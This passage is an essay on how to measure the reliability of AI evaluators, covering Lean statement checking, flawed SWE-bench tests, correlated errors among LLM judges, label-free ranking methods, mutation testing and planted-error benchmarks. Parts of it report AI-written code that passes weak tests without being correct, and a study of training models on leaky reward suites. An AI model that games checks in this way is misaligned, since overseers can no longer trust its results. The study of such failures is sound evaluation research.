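So the regress appears here, and it stops after a few steps. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so something has to remain an assumption. Mathematicians accept set theory on other grounds, as step 5 requires, partly because about a century of heavy use has turned up no contradiction. The proof checker is a counterexample only to the idea that every automatic check is as doubtful as the thing it checks.

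### Someone still has to read the statement

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one someone intended.

This was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.

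Other cases are harder. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, under which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because it can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Code can also fail to match the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard's Xena post reports that for around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of the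 papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, from 1960, and the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them AI-generated versions of objects that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This seems reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, since most slips in the definitions would have made the statement false. A proof would be much weaker evidence that a new conjecture had been stated correctly.

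Even so, the saving is large. A person has to check the statement once, however many candidate proofs the search goes on to generate.

### Why unit tests are a weaker place to stop

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs that someone thought of, so it is less reliable than a proof checker, which works from a formal statement that covers every case it describes. Tests can also enforce requirements that nobody told the programmer about.

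SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark from 2023, has both problems. It gives a model issues that were already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects and grades each fix with the project's tests. In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to help remove bad tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500. These were the problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

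| Main flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description never asked for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another case, the description covers one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

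The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. But even if all the other problems are sound, the 82 flawed ones are 16% of the 500, and each had passed three reviewers. Choosing problems this way also made the audit good at finding false rejects but poor at finding false accepts.

A flawed test can measure the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

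OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed 200 as broken. Engineers, working five to a task, counted 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. That problem was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

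The engineers looked only at flagged tasks, so the estimate of 30% leaves out any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed. To know how many there are, someone would have to measure the filter. Step 3 is therefore a fair description of test suites, even though running them involves no judgement.

### A better evaluator that is too expensive to use every time

Step 4 assumes that a search will use the best evaluator available, but a better evaluator can be too slow or expensive to use in every round and still be usable on a sample. For example, nobody would pay six engineers to review every patch in a search, but OpenAI could afford to have them review 138 problems.

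This applies to automatic evaluators as well. In Iacob and colleagues' coding searches, testing an agent means letting it work through a whole task, with many rounds of edits and tool calls, while an LLM reviewer normally needs a single query. They used both, and their search reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method, which used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens.

Another reason not to put the best evaluator in the search loop is that selection inflates the scores it is based on, as Hu and Tang's experiments showed. A search therefore needs some scores that played no part in choosing the winner.

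The number of candidates experts need to check depends on which error they want to measure. For the evaluator with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05, at a base rate of 0.05, experts can estimate the precision of 46% to within about 10 percentage points by checking 100 randomly chosen accepted candidates. False rejects are much harder to find because only 1.1% of the rejected candidates are good, so the experts would have to read about 900 of them to find ten.

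The experts' own mistakes also matter much more among the rejected candidates. Suppose they misjudge 5% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, independently of the evaluator. Among accepted candidates, these mistakes nearly cancel out, and the estimate of precision is still 46%. Among rejected candidates, the experts would call about 6% good when the true share is 1.1%. Combining the two samples, they would estimate t at about 0.43 instead of 0.8, so the evaluator would appear to reject more than half of the good candidates when it actually rejects a fifth.

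Sampling therefore addresses the "cheap" part of step 4 but not the "known to be better" part. Someone still needs a reason to trust the expensive evaluator, and must trust it a great deal when looking for rare errors.

### Scoring an evaluator by what its search produces

One could avoid judging verdicts by running the same search with each of two evaluators and preferring the one that leads to better work. This is sensible when the final product is easier to judge than the steps towards it. For example, an LLM judge could rank unfinished proof attempts, and its score would be the number of finished proofs that Lean's kernel accepted.

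When no such check exists, judging the results requires another evaluator. Iacob and colleagues compared two paper-writing agents, one from a search with a fixed reviewer and one from a search that also improved its reviewer. They gave both agents' papers to the same four automated reviewers, which accepted 1%, 12%, 64% and 10% of the first agent's papers and 2%, 43%, 81% and 29% of the second's. All four accepted more of the second agent's papers, which is some evidence that its search had the better evaluator. But their acceptance rates for that agent ranged from 2% to 81%, so the rates don't show how many of the papers are good. The second method also produced one of the four reviewers, which weakens the comparison a little.

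The reviewers agreed less about a third agent, which came from a much longer search of the second kind. Three of the four accepted more of its papers than of the second agent's, and the fourth accepted fewer.

The other difficulty is the number of tokens required. The searches behind the first two agents used 42.5 million and 44.6 million tokens, and each gives only one data point about its evaluator. Repeated searches with the same evaluator produce different results, so one pair of runs is weak evidence. If the typical difference between two evaluators is as large as the standard deviation between runs, detecting it reliably takes about 16 searches with each. At 42.5 million tokens per search, comparing two evaluators would take roughly 1.4 billion tokens.

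Even then, the experiment gives only a ranking, not the values of t and f. An evaluator with many false rejects can lead to the same final result as one with many false accepts, and anyone improving an evaluator needs to know which problem it has.

### Older versions of the problem

Philosophers have known the general problem since antiquity. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written around AD 200, lists five sceptical arguments for suspending judgement. Three of them correspond to the possible shapes of a chain of evaluators. Each proof may need another without end, the reasoning may start from an unproved assumption, or it may go in a circle. A later passage applies this to the *criterion* of truth, which is whatever people use to tell true from false. People need an accepted criterion to settle a dispute about which criterion is right, but they cannot have one until they settle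 the dispute.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived this problem in a 1973 lecture, *The Problem of the Criterion*, as a pair of questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? We seem to need an answer to each before we can answer the other. Chisholm called people who begin with a method "methodists" and people who begin with particular cases "particularists". He was a particularist, and admitted that this begs the question against the sceptic. In these terms, people who trust Lean because of its rules are methodists, and someone who tests an LLM judge on papers that everyone agrees are excellent or terrible is a particularist. Neither can prove that their starting point is right, but it may still be a good one.

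In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a scientific version of this problem, which he called the *experimenter's regress*. Around 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To tell which detectors were good, physicists had to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins contrasted this with building a type of laser, where there was no regress because anyone could see whether the laser worked.

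Collins concluded that experiments alone could not have settled the dispute over Weber's results. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed, arguing that Weber's critics had good reasons that didn't depend on already knowing whether he had detected gravitational waves. They had tested their detectors with artificial pulses of known strength and found mistakes in Weber's analysis. Franklin seems right about how much can be checked without knowing the answer. But the pulses were a good test only if real waves would affect a detector in a similar way, which Weber questioned.

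### How thermometers improved without a standard

The history of the thermometer is more encouraging. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people began with no reliable measure of temperature and ended up with very good ones. A mercury thermometer gives the right temperature at each mark only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Testing that directly requires already knowing the temperature.

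People first judged temperature by touch, which is good enough to tell boiling water from ice. They came to trust early instruments that showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, because the readings agreed with touch in clear cases. They then used the instruments to correct touch in other cases. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but the instrument gives the same reading both times.

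With such instruments, people could look for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was a poor one, since its temperature depends on the air pressure and even on the vessel. The steam above the water, at a standard pressure, was much steadier. So the instruments helped improve the standard that people then used to calibrate better instruments.

Fixed points don't determine what a thermometer should read between or beyond them. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperatures. If a type of thermometer measures temperature correctly, two thermometers of that type should give the same reading in the same conditions, even if they differ in construction. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed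 closely, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities.

This counted against mercury, but it didn't prove that air was right, because all air thermometers could share an error. Better evidence came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. Experiments on how gases cool as they expand then gave small corrections to the air thermometer. Those experiments relied on thermometers too, but the thermometers' errors were small enough that each correction left a smaller error. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*: people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then correct the first.

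An evaluator could improve in the same way, even without a perfect standard. But thermometer makers could rely on several physical regularities: ice melts at nearly the same temperature everywhere, different gases expand almost alike, and heat flows from hot things to cold ones. These regularities are largely independent, so a bad thermometer would sooner or later conflict with one of them. There are far fewer such regularities for the quality of a research paper. People can be confident that a paper is worse after someone has inserted a serious error, but they have no fixed reference, like the melting point of ice, for a merely good idea. A search also keeps producing candidates that suit its evaluator, while water doesn't change in response to the thermometer.

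### How much of the argument survives

The five steps show that no automatic method can score every evaluator on every kind of work without relying on something unchecked. They don't show that evaluators are impossible to measure. A fully general method faces a stronger obstacle, even when the goal is exact. By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can decide for every other program whether it behaves as specified, so no program can always supply the correct labels.

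Some domains have an automatic score. Lean can check proofs of an agreed statement, and a short program can score a mathematical construction by computing its size or density exactly. Test suites partly score code, though they contain errors that take people a lot of work to find. Research papers, research ideas and other work that nobody can specify exactly have no automatic score, so any measurement of an evaluator has to begin with labels or assumptions from somewhere else.

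## What agreement between evaluators can and cannot show

Anyone can run several evaluators on the same candidates and count how often they agree, without using reference labels. (Consistency, by contrast, compares an evaluator only with itself.) If accurate evaluators tend to agree with one another, these counts might be enough to tell which ones are accurate. That would also avoid the regress, because people could test the evaluators against each other without having to trust any of them at the start.

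If three judges make unrelated mistakes, a one-line formula gives the accuracy of each from how often they agree. But it is hard to know whether their mistakes are unrelated, and for language models they usually aren't.

### Two judges

Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose their errors are also independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the candidates, and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong judges always agree because there are only two possible verdicts, so this pair agrees on 64% + 4% = 68% of the candidates.

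Two judges who are each right only 60% of the time can also agree on 68% of the candidates if their mistakes overlap. This happens when both are right on 44% of the candidates, both are wrong on 24%, and each is right alone on another 16%.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 80% of the time, independent errors | 64% | 4% | 68% | 32% |
| Each right 60% of the time, overlapping errors | 44% | 24% | 68% | 32% |

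Without labels, we can see only the last two columns, which are the same for both pairs. But when the two judges agree, they are right 94% of the time in the 80% pair and 65% in the 60% pair.

Disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement because, like an evaluator's contradictions, it puts a lower limit on their errors. If they disagree on 32% of candidates, one is right and the other wrong each time, so their average accuracy must be between 16% and 84%. This range widens as they agree more, and if they never disagree, their average accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

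The agreement rate also depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that are good. Suppose two judges make independent errors, and each accepts 80% of good candidates (t = 0.8) and 5% of bad ones (f = 0.05). They agree on 79% of candidates when half are good and on 89% when one in twenty is. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, falls from 0.58 to 0.33, even though the judges' error rates are the same in both cases. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives this as a reason to estimate error rates directly where possible.

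### What a third judge adds

A candidate's true label is +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and a judge's verdict uses the same labels. The product of the verdict and the true label is then +1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong. For a judge with accuracy a, this product averages 2a − 1, which is 0 for a judge who flips a coin and 1 for a judge who is always right.

Two verdicts multiplied together give +1 when the judges agree and −1 when they don't. The average, c, is therefore twice the agreement rate minus one. Multiplying both verdicts by the truth changes nothing, because the truth times itself is 1. If the errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

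c12 = (2a1 − 1)(2a2 − 1).

With two judges, this is one equation with two unknowns. A third judge brings two more equations and only one more unknown. Multiplying c12 by c13 and dividing by c23 cancels everything except the first judge's accuracy:

(2a1 − 1)² = c12 × c13 / c23.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of candidates, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c12 = 0.48, c13 = 0.32 and c23 = 0.24, and the formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so 2a1 − 1 = 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to estimate the accuracy of noisy sources of training labels, such as hand-written rules.

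A square root can be negative, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit these figures equally well. Ruling them out requires assuming that the judges are better than chance, which is usually safe. The formula may divide by zero if any judge is exactly at chance. The derivation also assumes that each judge is equally accurate on good and bad candidates.

That last assumption is a poor one for a search, which requires separate values of t and f. Three judges are still barely enough to estimate both. The seven unknowns are t and f for each judge, plus the base rate. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, and the shares of those patterns must add up to one, so they supply seven independent numbers. Two judges supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

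### Anaesthetists, skin tests and X-rays

These methods come from medicine, where the true diagnosis is often unavailable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of individual observers from patient records, using a method that allows more than two possible answers. In one application, five anaesthetists had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a guess about each patient, such as the majority opinion, and scores every observer against these guesses. It then uses the scores to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

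Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two tests are enough to estimate their error rates when both are applied to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three numbers, which together match the six unknowns: four error rates and two disease rates. The two-pool calculation in the previous section required knowing the share of good candidates in each pool. Here the disease rates can be unknown as long as they differ, because the second test makes up for the missing information.

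They tried this method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. It estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Laboratory cultures had confirmed the disease in 362 patients, so the estimated miss rates could be checked. Among those patients, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

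The match is impressive, particularly since both tests were skin tests, and Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But they also had to assume that each test's error rates were the same in both populations. A search could use its early and late candidates as the two populations, but t and f probably get worse from the early candidates to the late ones.

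In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. An estimated 5.4% of the men had it, and the readers missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. With only about 90 cases, the standard errors on those three figures were 11 to 17 percentage points. Walter and Irwig point out that although reader 2 looks the worst, the data are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making the same mistakes. The method assumes that readers make mistakes independently, but it had to estimate seven unknowns from seven numbers, which left no data to test that assumption.

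### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

Shared mistakes can make less accurate judges look more accurate than a better one. Suppose judge 1 is right 90% of the time, and judges 2 and 3 are versions of one model, each right 70% of the time. Judges 2 and 3 agree with each other on 90% of candidates. Judge 1's errors are unrelated to theirs, so it agrees with each of them on 66%. The formula then estimates judge 1's accuracy at 68% and the other two judges' at 95% each.

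A fourth judge supplies more numbers than there are unknowns, so one can test whether the independent-errors model fits. The test could reveal a pair of near-copies, but it cannot detect some shared mistakes, however many judges there are. Suppose every judge responds to polish, identifies it correctly 80% of the time, and makes errors about it independently of the others. Suppose also that two thirds of good candidates are polished and two thirds of bad ones are unpolished. Each judge is then right about quality 60% of the time, and any two are both right on 44% of candidates and both wrong on 24%, as in the 60% pair above. The model fits perfectly, but the 80% accuracy the formula gives is the judges' accuracy at detecting polish.

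### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts as reasons to expect overlap between judges. It proposes modelling this dependence explicitly. This is sensible, but it adds unknowns, and such a model still can't distinguish quality from something else that every judge responds to.

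The largest measurement of shared errors is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

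Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would score above chance on these measures. For yes-or-no verdicts, the key question is whether judges are wrong about the same items. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine LLMs from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people.

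The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same arithmetic as Arbuzov's formula for averaging biased judges, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. But on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges, and on a different task with objective labels it was equivalent to 2.0.

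Kohli ran Dawid and Skene's method on the panel's verdicts. The method was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly below the 72.0% for a plain majority vote and far below the 94% that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached. On a different reasoning task, it did slightly better than the vote, 89.5% against 88.7%.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

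To see what the overlap does to a search, consider a rule that keeps a candidate only if two judges both accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both accept something false. If the judges' false accept rates are f1 and f2 and ρ is the correlation between their false accepts, it is

f1 f2 + ρ √(f1(1 − f1) f2(1 − f2)).

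Suppose two judges each accept 5% of bad items (f1 = f2 = 0.05). The chance that both accept the same bad item is 0.25% if their errors are independent and 2.1% if their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.39. If 5% of all items are good and each judge accepts 80% of those (t = 0.8), one judge alone has a precision of 46%. Requiring a second judge to accept the item as well raises precision to 93% if the judges' errors are independent, but only to 64% if false accepts and false rejects are both correlated at 0.39. The second judge is still worth adding, but it would be a mistake to report 93% when the errors are correlated.

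Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one would hope. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activations of 15 open-weight models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two judges mattered at least as much as their correlation.

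Some shared mistakes can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. In comparisons of the models' text verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and these contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. A search could run a similar check by asking judges whether a new version is better than its parent and, separately, whether the parent is better. This check gives only a minimum for shared errors, because two judges who both accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two judges who are right. It also finds fewer errors when judges are better at avoiding contradictions.

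### Rankings without labels

Ranking several systems is easier than measuring them. If a judge has the same t and f for every system, and t is above f, ranking the systems by pass rate gives their true order. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this and shows that it no longer holds when there are three or more possible scores, even with unlimited data.

The same scores can be consistent with opposite rankings of two systems, depending on which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose a judge gives system A a score of 1 on 25% of its answers and 2 on the other 75%. System B gets 1 on 50%, 2 on 15% and 3 on 35%. If the judge is always right, B is better, with an average of 1.85 against 1.75. Now suppose instead that the judge marks a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2 as a 1, and makes no other mistakes. Then all of A's answers deserved a 2, and A is better,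 with a true average of 2.00 against 1.90.

Vossler and colleagues respond by expressing their assumptions about the judge as probabilities and checking how much the ranking changes when those assumptions change. Even the two-score result requires judges that treat every system alike, though not their own outputs, since other judges can score those. Kim and colleagues found unequal treatment when they used one model's answers as the answer key. The key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the answers.

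Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, estimate the systems' quality and the judges' reliability together. The judges compare answers in pairs, and judge k prefers system i to system j with probability

σ(γk(si − sj)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here si is the quality of system i, and γk measures how sharply judge k responds to differences in quality. In one experiment the fitted γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.5. When two systems are half a unit apart, the judge with the highest γ prefers the better one 85% of the time and the judge with the lowest prefers it 51% of the time, so the method gives the weaker judge's verdicts hardly any weight. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, the resulting ranking correlated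 at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges were treated alike.

Instead of using labels, the method assumes that all the judges respond to one common scale in the same direction and that their errors are otherwise independent. That scale may not be quality. If most judges prefer longer answers, s could largely measure length, and the judge most influenced by length would get the highest γ. Xu and colleagues say that γ does not measure objective correctness. The match with human votes is good evidence that the scale was the right one for chatbots in that dataset, but the check relied on human judgments.

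In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, people label a small sample, a judge labels that sample and a much larger one, and the method estimates t, f and the base rate together. It restricts t and f to ranges that are plausible given the human-labelled sample. For example, if the judge had caught 16 of 20 known failures, the method would restrict its catch rate to between roughly 67% and 87%. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when t and f could vary with the judge's confidence. It assumes that the human labels are correct and that the small sample resembles the larger one.

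Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, whatever correction is used.

### Two test suites that disagree

Comparing mechanical checks with each other raises the same problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) studied short Python tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and another project has generated about a hundred more. Zhang trained small language models to write code, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in one arm and programs that passed the extra tests in the other.

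Zhang preregistered the main analysis before the data existed. Training on the weaker tests lowered performance on unseen tasks by at most 0.75 percentage points, within the 1.5-point margin set in advance. So the finding that training can work despite some wrong verdicts seems to extend to tests that pass the same wrong program every time, at least for models this small and training runs this short.

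In the main experiment, 2,821 of the rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang checked every one against written rules and confirmed only 48% as false accepts. Under the first version of the rules, the figure had been 69%. In many of the other cases the extra tests were at fault, for instance because they used inputs that the task ruled out. Disagreement between the two test suites was a good way to find suspicious programs, but it didn't show which suite was wrong.

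Zhang then had AI judges read code without running it and try to tell the small models' confirmed false accepts from real passes. Zhang measured this by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random real pass above a random false accept, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96, DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro 0.79, compared with about 0.65 for using code length alone. GPT-5.6 had reviewed the project's files before, though Zhang removed the tasks it was known to have seen. When DeepSeek and MiMo judged their own programs, they scored only 0.62 and 0.64.

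Zhang warns against concluding that models are blind to their own mistakes, because the two sets of programs are different and a strong model's mistakes may be harder for anyone to find. When DeepSeek and MiMo also judged each other's programs, all four scores were between 0.59 and 0.64. On DeepSeek's programs, the two judges' scores differed by 0.025, with an interval that included zero, so the experiment didn't settle whether authorship matters. Scores on these programs were low whichever model judged them. Either shared blind spots or subtle mistakes would produce this result.

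Even 0.62 may be too high. Around 80% of the false accepts came from tasks with no real pass to compare them with, so the judges may partly have been recognising which tasks had weak tests. Testing DeepSeek only on the small models' code would have made it look like an excellent judge, but it was not much better than guessing on code from models as strong as itself.

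## Testing an evaluator with planted errors and known rankings

Comparing evaluators with each other doesn't show which of them is right. A tester can check an evaluator without labelling every item by using tests whose right answer is known in advance. The tester can plant errors in good work and see whether the evaluator detects them, or have the evaluator score work from several systems whose ranking by ability is already known and see whether the scores match that ranking.

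### Breaking a program to test its tests

Software engineers have long used planted errors to check test suites, a method called *mutation testing*. A tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a block of statements, and then runs the tests again on the changed program, called a *mutant*. The suite has "killed" the mutant if at least one test now fails, and a mutant that survives may indicate a gap in the suite. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, so one minus that score estimates f, the false accept rate, for errors of this kind.

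A change that the test suite fails to detect does not always reveal a gap in the suite, because some changes make no difference to what a program does. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* that no algorithm can identify all of these changes, called equivalent mutants, and assume that they are rare enough to ignore.

Catching mutants is useful only if it correlates with catching real bugs. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just et al.) found this correlation in a study of 357 real faults from five open-source programs, even after accounting for how much of the code each test suite ran. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković et al., 2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed. For 70% of them, at least one mutant survived the tests that existed before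 the fix but not the tests that came with it. A developer who had seen that mutant earlier and written a test for it could well have caught the bug.

They also examined 50 of the bugs that had no such mutant. In 27 cases, a stronger or additional type of mutation might have helped. In the other 23, they found no obvious mutation to try, often because the mistake was in a configuration or specification. They conclude that mutation testing can assess whether an algorithm is correctly implemented, but not whether it is the correct algorithm.

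A large number of mutants can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. When Petrović and colleagues made several mutants of the same line, more than 90% of the time the tests killed either all of them or none. A tester may therefore learn little more from a thousand mutants than from a few hundred.

It matters who chooses the errors. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes tests for an air traffic simulator. One checks the width of the racetrack-shaped path that a waiting aircraft flies. A mutant, meaning a version of the program with a planted error, cut the speed from 230 to 200 knots and made the path 24% narrower. The test's tolerance was 6%, but it still passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own code at the same wrong speed. Canedo had already tried each test on a hand-picked error, but the person who picks the error has the same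 blind spots as the person who wrote the test, and Canedo did both. After Canedo changed this test to use published flight procedures, it caught 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program.

### Planting errors in research

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, do something similar with LLM judges of research agents, which search for information and write cited reports. Each of the 472 items in their test, REFLECT, pairs an agent's report, or the record of its searches and reasoning, with a copy in which an LLM has put an error in one place. There are 17 types of error, such as citing the wrong source or repeating an earlier search. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise checked that each edited version had the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other serious problem. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.86).

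A judge scores the two versions separately and is right if the original gets the higher score. The best of the 14 judges was right on 45.7% of the pairs with a reasoning error, 54.5% of those with a tool-use error, and 47.5% of those with an error in the final report.

These results look no better than tossing a coin, but they count ties as misses. A judge's score was the average of a few ratings on a short scale, and one small error in a long report can easily leave every rating unchanged. Some ties are reasonable. One planted error changes "admits" to "admit" in a sentence about differential equations, and a good reviewer might give both versions the same mark. Another changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound, which makes the sentence false. If those two versions tied, a search would have no basis for keeping the true one.

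Judges did better when they saw only the affected step instead of the whole record. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But in a real search nothing marks where the error is, so the judge would have to score every step. Judges did worse when they had to pick the original from a group with four to seven damaged versions, which is closer to what they would do in a search.

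*ProReviewer* (2026) tested automated paper reviewers in the same way, using 115 papers that each had one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer mentioned the planted error in 27% of the papers. A reviewer could raise this figure by listing more weaknesses, because the test doesn't penalize wrong complaints.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI conference papers. To control how serious each one was, they had an LLM map how the statements in a paper support each other, then contradicted statements at different distances from a main claim. Automated reviewers missed more of the contradictions that were further from a main claim.

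Because there were so many reviews to check, another LLM, o3, judged whether each one had found the contradiction. It almost never credited a review of an undamaged paper with finding a contradiction, but it recognised only 86.8% of the correct detections in a sample from one system. At those rates, a measured detection rate of 50% would mean a true rate of about 58%.

### Nothing planted does not mean nothing wrong

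Planted errors give an estimate of f. The same test can give an unreliable false reject rate if we count how often the evaluator flags items without a planted error, as Selvam and Ghosh (2026) show in *Eval-Pair Matrix*.

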